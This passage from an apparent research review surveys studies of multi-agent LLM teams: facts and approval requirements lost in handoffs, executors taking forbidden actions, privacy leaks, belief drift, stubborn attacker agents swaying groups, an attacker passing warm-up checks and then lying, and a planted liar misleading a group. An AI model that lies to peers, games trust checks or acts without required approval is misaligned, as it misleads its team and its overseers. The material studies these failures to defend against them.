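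Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, gave the same tasks to three arrangements of agents. The agents carried out customer checks for a bank, whose policy determined when they had to refer a case to someone else. In the first arrangement, one agent did all the work. In the second, three agents worked in a chain, and in the third, a coordinator delegated work to subagents. In the second and third, each agent could read only the previous agent's summary or report.

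The table shows how often a relevant fact an agent had found was missing from the handoffs when it had to pass through two of them.

| Model | One agent | Chain | Coordinator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent had no handoffs, so its handoff losses are zero by definition. Dividing the work among agents made these losses possible, but how often they happened depended largely on the model. Losses were severe with Qwen2.5-32B, while GPT 4.1 mini had almost none.

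When an earlier agent left out a fact, the final agent could err in either direction. In some cases, the agents did not pass on that a company had a hidden owner, so the team did not screen that person. In others, a customer shared a politician's name but had a different nationality and date of birth. The handoff left out these differences, and the team referred an innocent customer for investigation.

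The counts are small, and the teams handled a case fully correctly in only 8 of 596 runs. The study therefore provides useful evidence about handoffs but little evidence about which arrangement would do the whole job best.

### Constraints that survive without being followed

A requirement can remain in every message and still stop affecting what the agents do. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift". Searching the messages for the requirement's label would not detect the drift, because the label is still there.

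Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested a three-step pipeline on business tasks in which an action needed an approval that nobody had given. A reviewer identified the missing approval in all 1,296 runs. A second step then produced a handoff, and an executor chose an action. When the handoff included the reviewer's finding unchanged, the executor never chose the forbidden action.

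Other handoffs left the approval for a later agent to sort out. In 76.7% of these, the missing approval no longer worked as a reason to stop, and the executor chose the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. Repeated summarising weakened 97.2% of handoffs but led to the forbidden action in only 31.9% of runs. Counting only bad final actions would therefore miss most of the damage to the summaries.

The executor had instructions to trust the handoff and not to treat caveats as reasons to stop. The forbidden-action rates therefore apply to agents that rely heavily on earlier work, and a more cautious executor would probably take forbidden actions less often.

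The researchers also tried to repair 64 handoffs. Without a repair, the executor chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they added to the handoff a clear instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person responsible for it and a safe alternative. Telling the executor to check for authorization lowered the rate to 1.6% but left the handoff unchanged, so a later agent that read it without that instruction could still make the mistake.

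Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, found that summaries also tend to drop restrictions on who may see private information. They scored how well restrictions survived on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was about 0.80 in summaries with no length limit and 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words, while nearly all the facts needed for the task survived. A single agent that worked without a handoff and could read all the original restrictions revealed private information more often than an agent working from a handoff.

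Models revealed restricted information much more often when the restriction was vague. With wording such as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini revealed the information in 73% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 50%. With explicit restrictions, every model tested revealed it in fewer than 15% of cases. A list of permitted recipients, which the researchers compiled from the correct answers, reduced leaks to 0 of 48 cases for both models. When the researchers put errors in the list, the information leaked in 44 of 48 cases, so a structured record helps only if its contents are correct.

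## Belief drift in large populations of agents

An agent's confidence in a claim can shift slightly each time it reads a peer's message. If these shifts are mostly in the same direction, they can lead a whole population to a belief that few of its members held at the start. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured these shifts in eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and concluded that the base model and the wording of messages determine what a population ends up believing, while its communication structure hardly matters.

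### DeGroot averaging

The theory that Dhayalkar wanted to test goes back to a model of group opinion that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent's belief is a number from 0 to 1, the probability it gives to a claim. In each round, the agent replaces its belief with a weighted average of the beliefs it can see, including its own:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. An agent's weights are never negative and add up to 1, and a weight is zero where there is no link. An agent with a belief of 0.50 that gives weight 0.4 to a peer at 0.80 and 0.6 to itself moves to 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.62.

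If the graph is connected, all the beliefs normally converge on one value. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for this value, Σ πᵢ·xᵢ(0), where xᵢ(0) is agent i's starting belief and πᵢ measures how central the agent is. When all agents have equal total influence, every πᵢ is 1/N and the group settles on the average of its starting beliefs. In that case, the average stays the same throughout the discussion, and the graph affects only how quickly the agents agree.

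### The weight a model gives to a peer

To find out whether language models average in this way, Dhayalkar measured the weight directly:

λ = (new belief − old belief) / (peer's belief − old belief)

Suppose an agent's belief starts at 0.50 and its peer's is 0.80. If the agent moves to 0.62, the weight it gives its peer is 0.12/0.30 = 0.4, which is ordinary averaging. If it moves to 0.44, the weight is −0.06/0.30 = −0.2. The agent has moved away from its peer, which ordinary averaging cannot produce.

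Each measurement used a short conversation in which the model had already stated a percentage for a claim and then read a peer's percentage. Dhayalkar calculated the new belief from the probabilities the model gave to every possible two-digit answer, so random sampling did not affect it. The experiment covered 45 claims (15 true, 15 common myths and 15 unsettled), seven starting beliefs, seven peer beliefs and four ways of wording the peer's message. There were 73,080 exchanges in total, including control trials in which the model had to reconsider without hearing from a peer.

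Among exchanges in which the two beliefs were well apart, the weight was negative in 4.7% for Mistral-7B and 24.2% for Gemma-2-9B. Dhayalkar calls this repulsion, but the control trials suggest another explanation for many of these cases, because models also change their answers when nobody disagrees with them. If an agent would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.35 by itself but dropped only to 0.44, the peer pulled it up.

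Gemma-2-9B moved outside the range of the two beliefs in 38.0% of all exchanges. It did so against the direction it took in the control trials in only 4.9% of all exchanges, or about 430. About 1,220 exchanges had a negative weight, so by a rough estimate from the published figures, Gemma's own drift could explain at least 64% of its apparent repulsion.

### How small movements add up

Drift is the change in a group's average belief in a claim that comes from the way its agents update. If the average starts at 0.30 and rises by 0.02 a round, it reaches 0.90 after 30 rounds. A group that starts at 0.50 gets there after 20 rounds, so the starting belief affects the time taken but not the outcome. If the claim is false, the group becomes confident in it without receiving any new evidence.

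Treating drift as constant is a simplification. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, studied dialogues between two agents on 12 topics and described drift as a pull towards a fixed position on each topic. The pull was stronger the further an agent was from that position, and most of the movement happened in the first round or two. In most of the six models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the pull had more influence than the other agent's opinion. The position depends on training, since fine-tuning one model on messages about climate change moved its position towards the opinions in those messages. Drift doesn't require a communication structure, since two agents have almost none.

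### Groups of 12 and simulations of 10,000

In a second experiment, Dhayalkar arranged groups of 12 agents, all running on the same model, in a fully connected network, a ring, a star or a small-world graph, which has mostly local links and a few long-distance ones. In each of eight rounds, every agent read what one neighbour had written. The 640 groups discussed four claims. One was true (water expands when it freezes), two were false (the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and humans use only 10% of their brains), and one was unsettled.

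Running real models in much larger populations would have cost too much, so for the third experiment Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a function that predicts an agent's next belief, and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. He varied the graph, the average starting belief and the share of agents whose beliefs stayed fixed, which gave 1,620 runs per model.

DeGroot averaging made errors 1.28 to 4.05 times as large as the function's when predicting the real agents' next move. This comparison favours the function because Dhayalkar built it from each model's responses to the same claims but fixed the DeGroot weight at 0.5 for every model.

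The table shows the average drift per exchange and what the simulated populations concluded about the two false claims.

| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Simulated populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believed them |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believed them |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | Rejected them |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Believed them in 83% of runs |
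| Gemma-3-4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Believed them in 88% of runs |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | Rejected them |
| Mistral-7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | Rejected them |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | Rejected them |

The two smallest models' belief in a claim rose by about the same amount whether it was true or false, so they were agreeing with claims rather than judging them. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at telling true claims from false ones, and its real groups of 12 ended with an average belief of 0.14 in the false claims, compared with 0.35 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.47 for Mistral-7B, 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B. Mistral's 0.47 is closer to indecision than to rejection. As in some of the earlier tests of conformity, larger models were not reliably more resistant. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected claims that the 7-billion one accepted, although the smaller model's real groups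 also ended below 0.5 on the true claim.

In these real groups, changing the communication structure moved a model's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved final belief by up to 0.82. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B differ by 0.65, so the smallest models don't fully explain the differences between models.

Two models in the table, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, don't fit the simple account of drift. On average they drifted slightly downwards on false claims, yet most of their populations ended up believing them. One likely reason is that the average covers 15 false claims, four wordings and every combination of starting beliefs, while the populations discussed only two of those claims, and most of the combinations soon stopped occurring. Dhayalkar suggests that designers measure a model's drift on known false claims before using it in a group. For these two models,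 the average would have given the wrong prediction, so a useful test would need claims and messages like those the group will handle.

### The wording of messages

The effect of a percentage can depend on the words around it. The neutral version of the peer's message gave only its estimate, such as "My estimate is 80%". The assertive version added a claim of certainty, and the hedged version added that the estimate was only a guess. A fourth, verbose version was about as long as the hedged one but expressed neither confidence nor doubt.

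Dhayalkar changed the wording in the simulations while keeping the graph and the starting beliefs the same. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average final belief was 0.30 under assertive wording and 0.61 under hedged wording, and in one matched set of runs, final beliefs under the four wordings differed by as much as 0.85. For the other models, the average gap between the highest and lowest of the four outcomes ranged from 0.12 to 0.36. Verbose wording never moved a model's average more than about 0.10 from the neutral result, so length explains little of the effect.

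Assertive messages lowered the average final belief in seven of the eight models. These averages combine true, false and unsettled claims, so a lower average isn't necessarily better. Every simulated agent used the same wording in every round. A real group would probably mix confident and hesitant messages, which might make the effect smaller.

These results suggest that an engineer who keeps the same model could change the outcome more by controlling how agents express confidence than by rearranging the links between them. Wording is part of the interaction design, so the results don't show that only the base model matters.

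### Whether the result contradicts the classical theory

The paper's title is stronger than its experiments support. In the simulations, the graph's algebraic connectivity, a standard measure of how well its parts are linked, explained none of the variation in the final average belief. But in classical theory, connectivity predicts how fast a group agrees. When the average belief is conserved, DeGroot's model gives the same end point in every connected graph, so it also predicts that connectivity will explain none of the variation in the final average.

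The shift in the average does contradict DeGroot's model. If the average were conserved, raising the starting average by 0.10 would raise the final one by 0.10. In the simulations, the final average rose by only 0.02 to 0.05 for four of the language models and hardly at all for three others.

Even in DeGroot's model, the graph can affect the group's final belief if some agents have more influence than others, because the result then depends on which agents start with which beliefs. Suppose the hub of a 12-agent star starts at 0.90 and the other 11 agents at 0.30, and each agent gives half its weight to the neighbour it reads. The group settles at 0.60, whereas a fully connected group with the same starting beliefs would settle near 0.35. If the starting beliefs are assigned at random, the hub is no more likely than any other agent to start high, and the difference averages out over many runs.

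Dhayalkar varied the average starting belief but did not report how he placed beliefs on the graph. He also reported no runs in which like-minded agents started next to each other. If he placed beliefs at random, nearly every large part of a 10,000-agent graph would have started with about the same mix of beliefs as the whole, so the graph's structure would have had little chance to affect the results.

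Each agent also read only one neighbour per round, however many it had, so extra links changed whom it might hear from but not how many messages it read. Similarly, the number of links cancelled out in Niu and colleagues' calculation with a fixed communication budget. In most of the small-team graph experiments, by contrast, an agent with more links also read more messages.

Yazici and colleagues tested separately where agents' opinions end up and how quickly they get there. They had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism in ordinary text for 80 rounds. Each agent started with a random stance (for, against or neutral), and another model scored how favourable its messages were. DeGroot's formula predicted the final stance correctly 32% of the time, no better than guessing among the three. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism,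 even when most agents had started on the other side. This supports Dhayalkar's view that the model's own leanings determine the outcome.

The speed of agreement did follow the theory. The number of rounds needed to halve the disagreement was close to

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, ignoring sign, of the table of weights wᵢⱼ. (It is a different quantity from algebraic connectivity, which often has the same symbol.) When it is 0.5, disagreement halves in one round. When it is 0.9, halving takes 6.6 rounds. Some of the variation in λ₂ came from telling agents how much weight to give their own opinions, so part of the match may only show that Gemini followed instructions. However, groups with more links also agreed faster.

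When a discussion is short, how fast a false belief spreads can matter as much as how far it eventually spreads, because a team that stops after three turns may finish before the belief has reached everyone. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), changing the network's structure gave little protection against invented claims but changed how soon they spread. Claims don't always spread faster in denser networks. Among Qwen models, the last agents to accept a claim did so after an average of 3.73 rounds in groups made up of two communities and 5.07 rounds in fully connected groups, possibly because agents with more neighbours received more conflicting messages.

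### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

DeGroot's model has no term for what an agent would believe by itself. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added one in 1990, and Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, fitted their model to groups of language model agents. An agent's next belief is

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ·sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)·[αᵢ·bᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ)·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·bⱼ(t)]

The first part pulls the agent back to its prior, the belief it held before reading its peers. The part in square brackets averages the agent's current belief with those of its peers.

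| Symbol | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| sᵢ | Prior belief | The base model, plus the agent's instructions and documents |
| γᵢ | Stubbornness, the pull towards the prior | Mainly the base model, though instructions can change it |
| αᵢ | Resistance to peers, the weight on the agent's current belief | Mainly the base model, though instructions can change it |
| wᵢⱼ | Weight given to peer j | Zero without a link; otherwise depends on trust and how persuasive the peer is |
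| N | Number of agents | The interaction design |

A false document enters this model through sᵢ, because it changes what an exposed agent believes before the discussion begins.

The prior can also explain some of the negative weights. For example, the agent that moved from 0.50 to 0.44 after reading a peer at 0.80 could have a prior of 0.20, a stubbornness of 0.4 and a resistance of two thirds. The weighted average of its current belief and the peer's would then be 0.60, and its next belief would be 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.44, because the prior lowers the belief by more than the peer raises it. The Friedkin-Johnsen model can therefore reproduce this movement. Dhayalkar is right that DeGroot's non-negative weights cannot, and neither can the alternative he considers, in which agents ignore opinions too far from their own.

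In the model, if every agent has the same prior and at least some stubbornness, they all end at that prior, whatever the graph. If they all start at 0.30 with a prior of 0.90 and a stubbornness of 0.1, they reach 0.36 after one round, 0.69 after ten and 0.87 after 30. This resembles the drift in Dhayalkar's populations, whose agents all ran on one model and read no documents of their own. If one agent in the model has a different prior, the graph helps determine how far that prior pulls the others.

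Abedini and colleagues tested groups of four, six and eight agents running on larger models than Dhayalkar's, including Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The agents answered questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. Over ten rounds, the fitted model accounted for 85 to 98% of the variance in their beliefs, depending on the base model and the task. When fitted only to rounds 0 to 7, it still accounted for 77 to 97% of the variance in rounds 8 to 10. Those later rounds were fairly easy to predict, since most groups' beliefs had nearly settled by then.

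### One stubborn agent

One agent in each of these groups could be an attacker instructed to defend a wrong answer, rebut its peers and never change its position. Abedini and colleagues derived formulas for the attacker's share of the group's final average belief. The table applies these formulas to groups of six in which each honest agent that reads the attacker alongside other peers gives the attacker a fifth of its attention. The first column shows the fraction of an honest agent's settled belief that comes from peers rather than its own prior. This fraction depends on γ and α.

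| Part of belief that comes from peers | Attacker at the hub of a star | Attacker in a fully connected group | Attacker at the edge of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The attacker's own belief accounts for one sixth, or 0.17, of each figure. An attacker at the edge of a star adds almost nothing to that if the model relies little on its peers. An attacker at the hub controls most of the outcome if the model relies on them more. If the honest agents give no weight to their priors, they all eventually adopt the attacker's belief, and the graph affects only how long this takes.

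In the experiments with six agents, an attacker at the hub made honest agents give up 65% of their initially correct answers, compared with 33% in a fully connected group and 24% when the attacker was at the edge. The base model had an effect of about the same size. In one setting, the rate ranged from 9% for GPT-OSS-120B to 49% for Ministral-3-14B, averaged over the three arrangements. The two comparisons used different mixes of instructions, so they can't establish whether the arrangement or the base model matters more.

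An operator can also change how much weight agents give their peers without removing any links. Abedini and colleagues scored the agents on ten warm-up questions with known answers and told each agent how much to trust its peers. With Qwen3-235B, this cut the attacker's success rate from 22% to 3%. An attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and then started lying succeeded 61% of the time. Checking the answers to a random fifth of the later questions reduced this to 8%.

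Dhayalkar found much less influence. His stubborn agents always reported a belief of 0.95, but even when they made up a tenth of the population, they moved the average belief by at most 0.15. The share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% with Qwen2.5-3B, and from 100% to 0% with Llama-3.1-8B. He concluded that stubborn agents divide a population rather than win it over.

The definition of consensus may account for part of this. A run counted as consensus only if the standard deviation of the agents' beliefs was below 0.12. Suppose 90% of agents agree exactly on 0.40 and the other 10%, the stubborn agents, stay at 0.95. The standard deviation is 0.3 × 0.55, or 0.165, so the run fails the test even though all the agents whose beliefs could change agree. This assumes that the calculation included the stubborn agents. The definition probably can't explain the whole fall for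 Llama, which failed the test on every claim, including the true one, where its agents' beliefs were high.

The small shift in the average is compatible with the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Suppose the honest agents in a large, fully connected group have a prior of 0.20 and get half of their settled belief from peers. If a tenth of the group stays at 0.95, the group's average rises from 0.20 to about 0.34. In addition, Dhayalkar's stubborn agents only repeated a number, while Abedini and colleagues' attackers gave arguments and often sat at the hub.

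### When the majority keeps a belief in place

Dhayalkar's populations mostly forgot where they had started, but others do not. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed each agent the current opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first position closely followed

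P = ½·[tanh(β·(m + h)) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents holding the first position minus the share holding the second, β is the model's tendency to follow the majority, and h is its bias towards the first position.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first position about 60% of the time. When 80% of the group holds the second position, m is −0.6 and an agent chooses the first only 12% of the time, so the group stays with the second position despite the model's preference for the first. If h is 0.6 instead, an agent facing the same majority chooses the first position half the time, and the group drifts back to the first position.

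With Gemma 3 27B, a group could stay stuck on the opinion the model did not prefer for more than 60% of opinion pairs. In one such case, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 changed the group's opinion, and the change lasted after they left. On a question about energy, where the model's preference was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

These groups had far more stubborn agents than Dhayalkar's, and an agent that sees everyone's opinion gets a much clearer view of the majority than one that reads a single neighbour. De Marzo and colleagues used only one communication structure, so their results cannot show how much the structure matters.

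### Structure and conventions in larger models

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) varied the network linking the agents. They simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents, whose choices followed response probabilities taken from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. In each round, pairs of linked agents tried to choose the same word from two options, and each agent remembered its last five attempts.

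The graph mostly affected how quickly agents agreed. QwQ agents with four neighbours each took up to 12 times as long to agree as those in a fully connected population. But in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs in every structure. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". "She" won at least 95% of runs in fully connected populations, but "he" won every run in populations of 100,000 with four neighbours each.

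Network structure could also determine whether agents agreed. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never settled on one word when fully connected, but always did when each had four fixed neighbours. When the simulation kept reshuffling those neighbours, agreement disappeared. So lasting contact between the same agents mattered, and Dhayalkar's measure of connectivity doesn't isolate its effect.

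Stubborn agents had much more influence here than in Dhayalkar's simulations, and their influence depended heavily on their position in the graph. On the graph with the largest hubs, the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn an established word was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. The share needed also depended on the model. Among agents with four neighbours each, the median share of randomly placed stubborn agents needed to overturn the preferred word was 12% with GPT-4o and 42% with QwQ.

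Neither word is correct, and the agents gain from matching each other, so these thresholds may not apply to factual claims. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence that network structure can affect how far a belief spreads. Beliefs spread further on clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are often linked to one another. The chance that an agent adopted a belief rose in an S-shaped curve as social support grew. Clustering can help a belief past the steep part of the curve because an agent hears it from several neighbours at once. Established beliefs were harder to dislodge than to prevent. A simple prior could make agents accept peers' claims readily or reject them every time.

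## Groups in which each agent holds part of the evidence

In the debates that Becker and colleagues ran, any agent could have answered the question alone, but in other groups the members have to communicate because none of them knows enough. Social psychologists call one version of this problem a hidden profile, after experiments that Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option. Each member also knows something the others don't, and the right option looks best only when the members combine what they know.

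Suppose the newspaper has three agents choose between two printing firms, and every reason counts equally. All three know that Firm A is cheaper and closer. One agent alone knows that Firm B prints faster, another that it makes fewer mistakes, and the third that it has a spare press. Each agent sees two reasons for A and one for B, so each prefers A. Together, they have three reasons for B and two for A.

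A vote without discussion would choose A unanimously. More voters wouldn't help, because they would all make the same mistake, and a better base model would still have two reasons for A and one for B. The agents have to share their clues, but a false report can then mislead the group. If the second agent falsely reports that A makes fewer mistakes, neither of the others can check, and the group counts three reasons for A and two for B.

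### Facts that nobody mentions

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks first released in 2025. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. One knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and another knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Only the two facts together suggest that the tunnel is unusable.

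Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most accurate after discussion, at 67.1%, while GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion. Accuracy after discussion therefore depended heavily on the base model, but a model's accuracy with all the facts did not reliably predict how well its groups would do.

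People also find these tasks hard. On three of them, discussion raised accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5% among people and from 0.8% to 23.3% among GPT-4.1 agents. When given all the facts, people were right 60.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 73.3% of the time. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis, which found that human groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew.

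The problem persists in newer models. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran the HiddenBench tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The group's majority vote was right in 24.6% of discussions, compared with 89.7% when the same model had every fact. A text search found only 1.7% of the private facts stated in full. The search would miss paraphrases, but these probably did not convey the missing facts either, because a separate agent that read the whole discussion did worse than one that read none of it (25.6% against 35.9%).

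The benchmark's prompt may be part of the cause, since it instructs agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. The models could use the facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues made every agent post all its facts at the start, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The starting accuracies in that test are surprisingly low. On the full benchmark, GPT-4.1 groups were right about 34% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash groups 55%, and the paper does not explain why the test's 18 tasks, mostly chosen at random, would be so much harder. Full disclosure would still add more than 40 points to the full-benchmark figure for each model.

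A model may weigh the facts badly even after all of them have been disclosed. In another experiment, Imel and colleagues gave a model notes containing all the facts, each labelled with the agents that had stated it. The model gave extra weight to facts with several names beside them, although those facts had several names only because the experimenters had given them to every agent. On hidden-profile tasks, removing the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%.

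### Agreeing too soon or not at all

Li and colleagues found that agents often settled on the option that the shared facts favoured before any agent had mentioned the private ones. Disagreement might delay this, so the researchers told GPT-4.1 agents to behave in ways ranging from very cooperative to very conflictual.

| Instruction | Agents with the right answer | Groups with a majority for the right answer |
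|---|---|---|
| Very cooperative | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| Cooperative | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Constructive | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Conflictual | 1.7% | 0% |
| Very conflictual | 25.8% | 0% |

For cooperative agents, the two columns are nearly equal, as happens when whole groups are right or wrong together. Very conflictual agents were right about as often, but the correct ones were never a majority in their group. The very conflictual agents' 25.8% accuracy is no better than guessing, so there is little sign that conflict helped them find the answer.

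The effect of a single dissenter varied widely between models. When one of four GPT-4.1 agents was told to oppose the others, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same change lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. A more structured discussion worked better across models. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. On the same 18 tasks as the disclosure test, accuracy reached 73 to 80% with all three models tested.

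Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical account of premature agreement. They compare what an agent says in the discussion with what it answers when asked privately. Their model uses three rates:

- c is the chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is the chance that its private answer then changes to match.
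- γ is the net rate at which open disagreement leads agents to the right answer.

When nearly everyone starts out wrong, the few agents that are right can win over the rest only if (1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently

c < γ/(γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

In tests with nine language models, groups generally gained less from discussion the more c exceeded this limit, although the relationship was unclear on one of the four benchmarks. Instructions to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. The task mattered about as much as the instructions.

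Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often, but their private answers followed the majority more readily. They also tended to share clues that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, but was worse at using it. The same model gained more from discussion with reasoning turned off. These agents could share at most one clue per message and could not argue in free text, so the effect may differ in ordinary conversation.

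### One false witness

*When Truth Is Distributed* examines groups in which every agent must share its evidence but one of them lies, whereas in HiddenBench the facts are true but agents fail to share them. In each of its 120 stories, characters move an object three to five times, and the agents have to work out where it ends up. Each of the five agents plays one character and knows only the moves that character made or saw. Their observations overlap, but no agent sees the whole sequence or knows where its own part fits in it.

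In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry, then goes to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and then back to the pantry. Amelia and Ella see the first move, Mason and Hannah the second, and Hannah and Lucas the third. Lucas sees the turnip reach its final location but cannot tell whether someone moved it again. The agents can reconstruct the sequence without Hannah by combining what Mason and Lucas saw with what either Amelia or Ella saw.

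Each story has an honest version and a deceptive one. In the deceptive version of the turnip story, Hannah falsely claims that the turnip was later moved back to the green bottle. The liar invents a move like this in a third of the stories. In another third, it pretends to have watched for longer than it did, and in the rest it presents an old report as a recent one.

The agents first answer privately from their own observations. They answer again after reading everyone's testimony on a shared board, and once more after each of three rounds of discussion. They can answer "unknown". The researchers ran both versions of every story once with teams based on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, for 360 runs per version. A majority means at least three of the four agents other than the liar. In the honest version, the count excludes the same character.

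| Result after three rounds | Everyone honest | One agent lying |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the planted location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| Majority for "unknown", or no majority | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for another location | 0.6% | 0.3% |

False testimony from the key witness did far more harm than hearing nothing from that witness. In a separate test with GPT-5.5, the key witness gave no evidence and left before the discussion, and the other agents reached a majority for the true location in 77.5% of stories. When the witness gave false testimony before leaving, this fell to 30.8%.

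### How early evidence sets the direction

Before the agents communicated, more than three quarters of individual answers were "unknown", and no group had a majority for the true location. Most of the difference between honest and deceptive runs appeared as soon as the agents read one another's testimony. The first row of the table below is calculated as the final figures minus the published changes during discussion.

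| Stage | True majority, everyone honest | True majority, one agent lying | Planted majority, one agent lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the testimony | 61.7% | 12.2% | 27.5% |
| After three rounds of discussion | 72.5% | 14.2% | 43.3% |

Discussion made honest groups more likely to agree on the truth and deceived groups more likely to agree on the planted false answer. The paper concludes that discussion strengthens whichever answer a group leans towards when it first pools its evidence. This fits the averages, but among deceived groups, discussion mostly moved undecided ones towards the planted answer and did not reduce the number with a majority for the truth.

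The liar also took part in these discussions, and its arguments may have caused some of that movement. They were probably not the main cause, because GPT-5.5 groups ended up in a similar position when the liar left before the discussion. This is another reason to check testimony before other agents read it.

The agents' citations show that the false testimony spread even to agents that had started with true evidence. Of the agents that in the first round relied only on the honest witness to the last move, 83% also cited the liar's testimony by the second round. Only 38% of those that had relied on the liar alone began citing the honest witness. Among agents that cited both, fewer than 45% voted for the true location.

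### A wrong answer or "unknown"

Failing to find the truth was not always a reasoning error in these experiments. By design, the deceptive stories left two final locations possible, depending on which of the two witnesses to the last move was unreliable. In the turnip story, no honest agent appears to have seen anything that rules out Hannah's extra move. The instructions warned that one source might be unreliable and allowed agents to answer "unknown" when the evidence supported more than one location.

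"Unknown" is therefore a defensible answer to the deceptive stories, so the 14.2% figure understates how well the groups reasoned. The 43.3% of groups that agreed on the planted location are a clearer sign of failure, because they accepted a definite answer to a question that was still open.

The three models failed in different ways. DeepSeek-v4-pro mostly erred by voting for the planted location, while Grok-4.5 more often answered "unknown" and failed to reach a consensus. But the study detected no difference between models in its main comparison, how much the lie increased the share of votes for the planted location.

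| Model | Increase in votes for the planted location | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0 points | 36.5 to 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 44.4 points | 37.5 to 51.0 |
| Grok-4.5 | 37.9 points | 32.1 to 44.0 |

The models may still differ in how easy they are to mislead. With 120 stories and one run of each version per model, every estimate is uncertain by at least six points in each direction. If we treat the estimates for DeepSeek and Grok as independent, the interval for their difference runs from about −2.5 to +15.5 points. The results are therefore compatible with no difference, or with one about a third as large as the effect of the lie.

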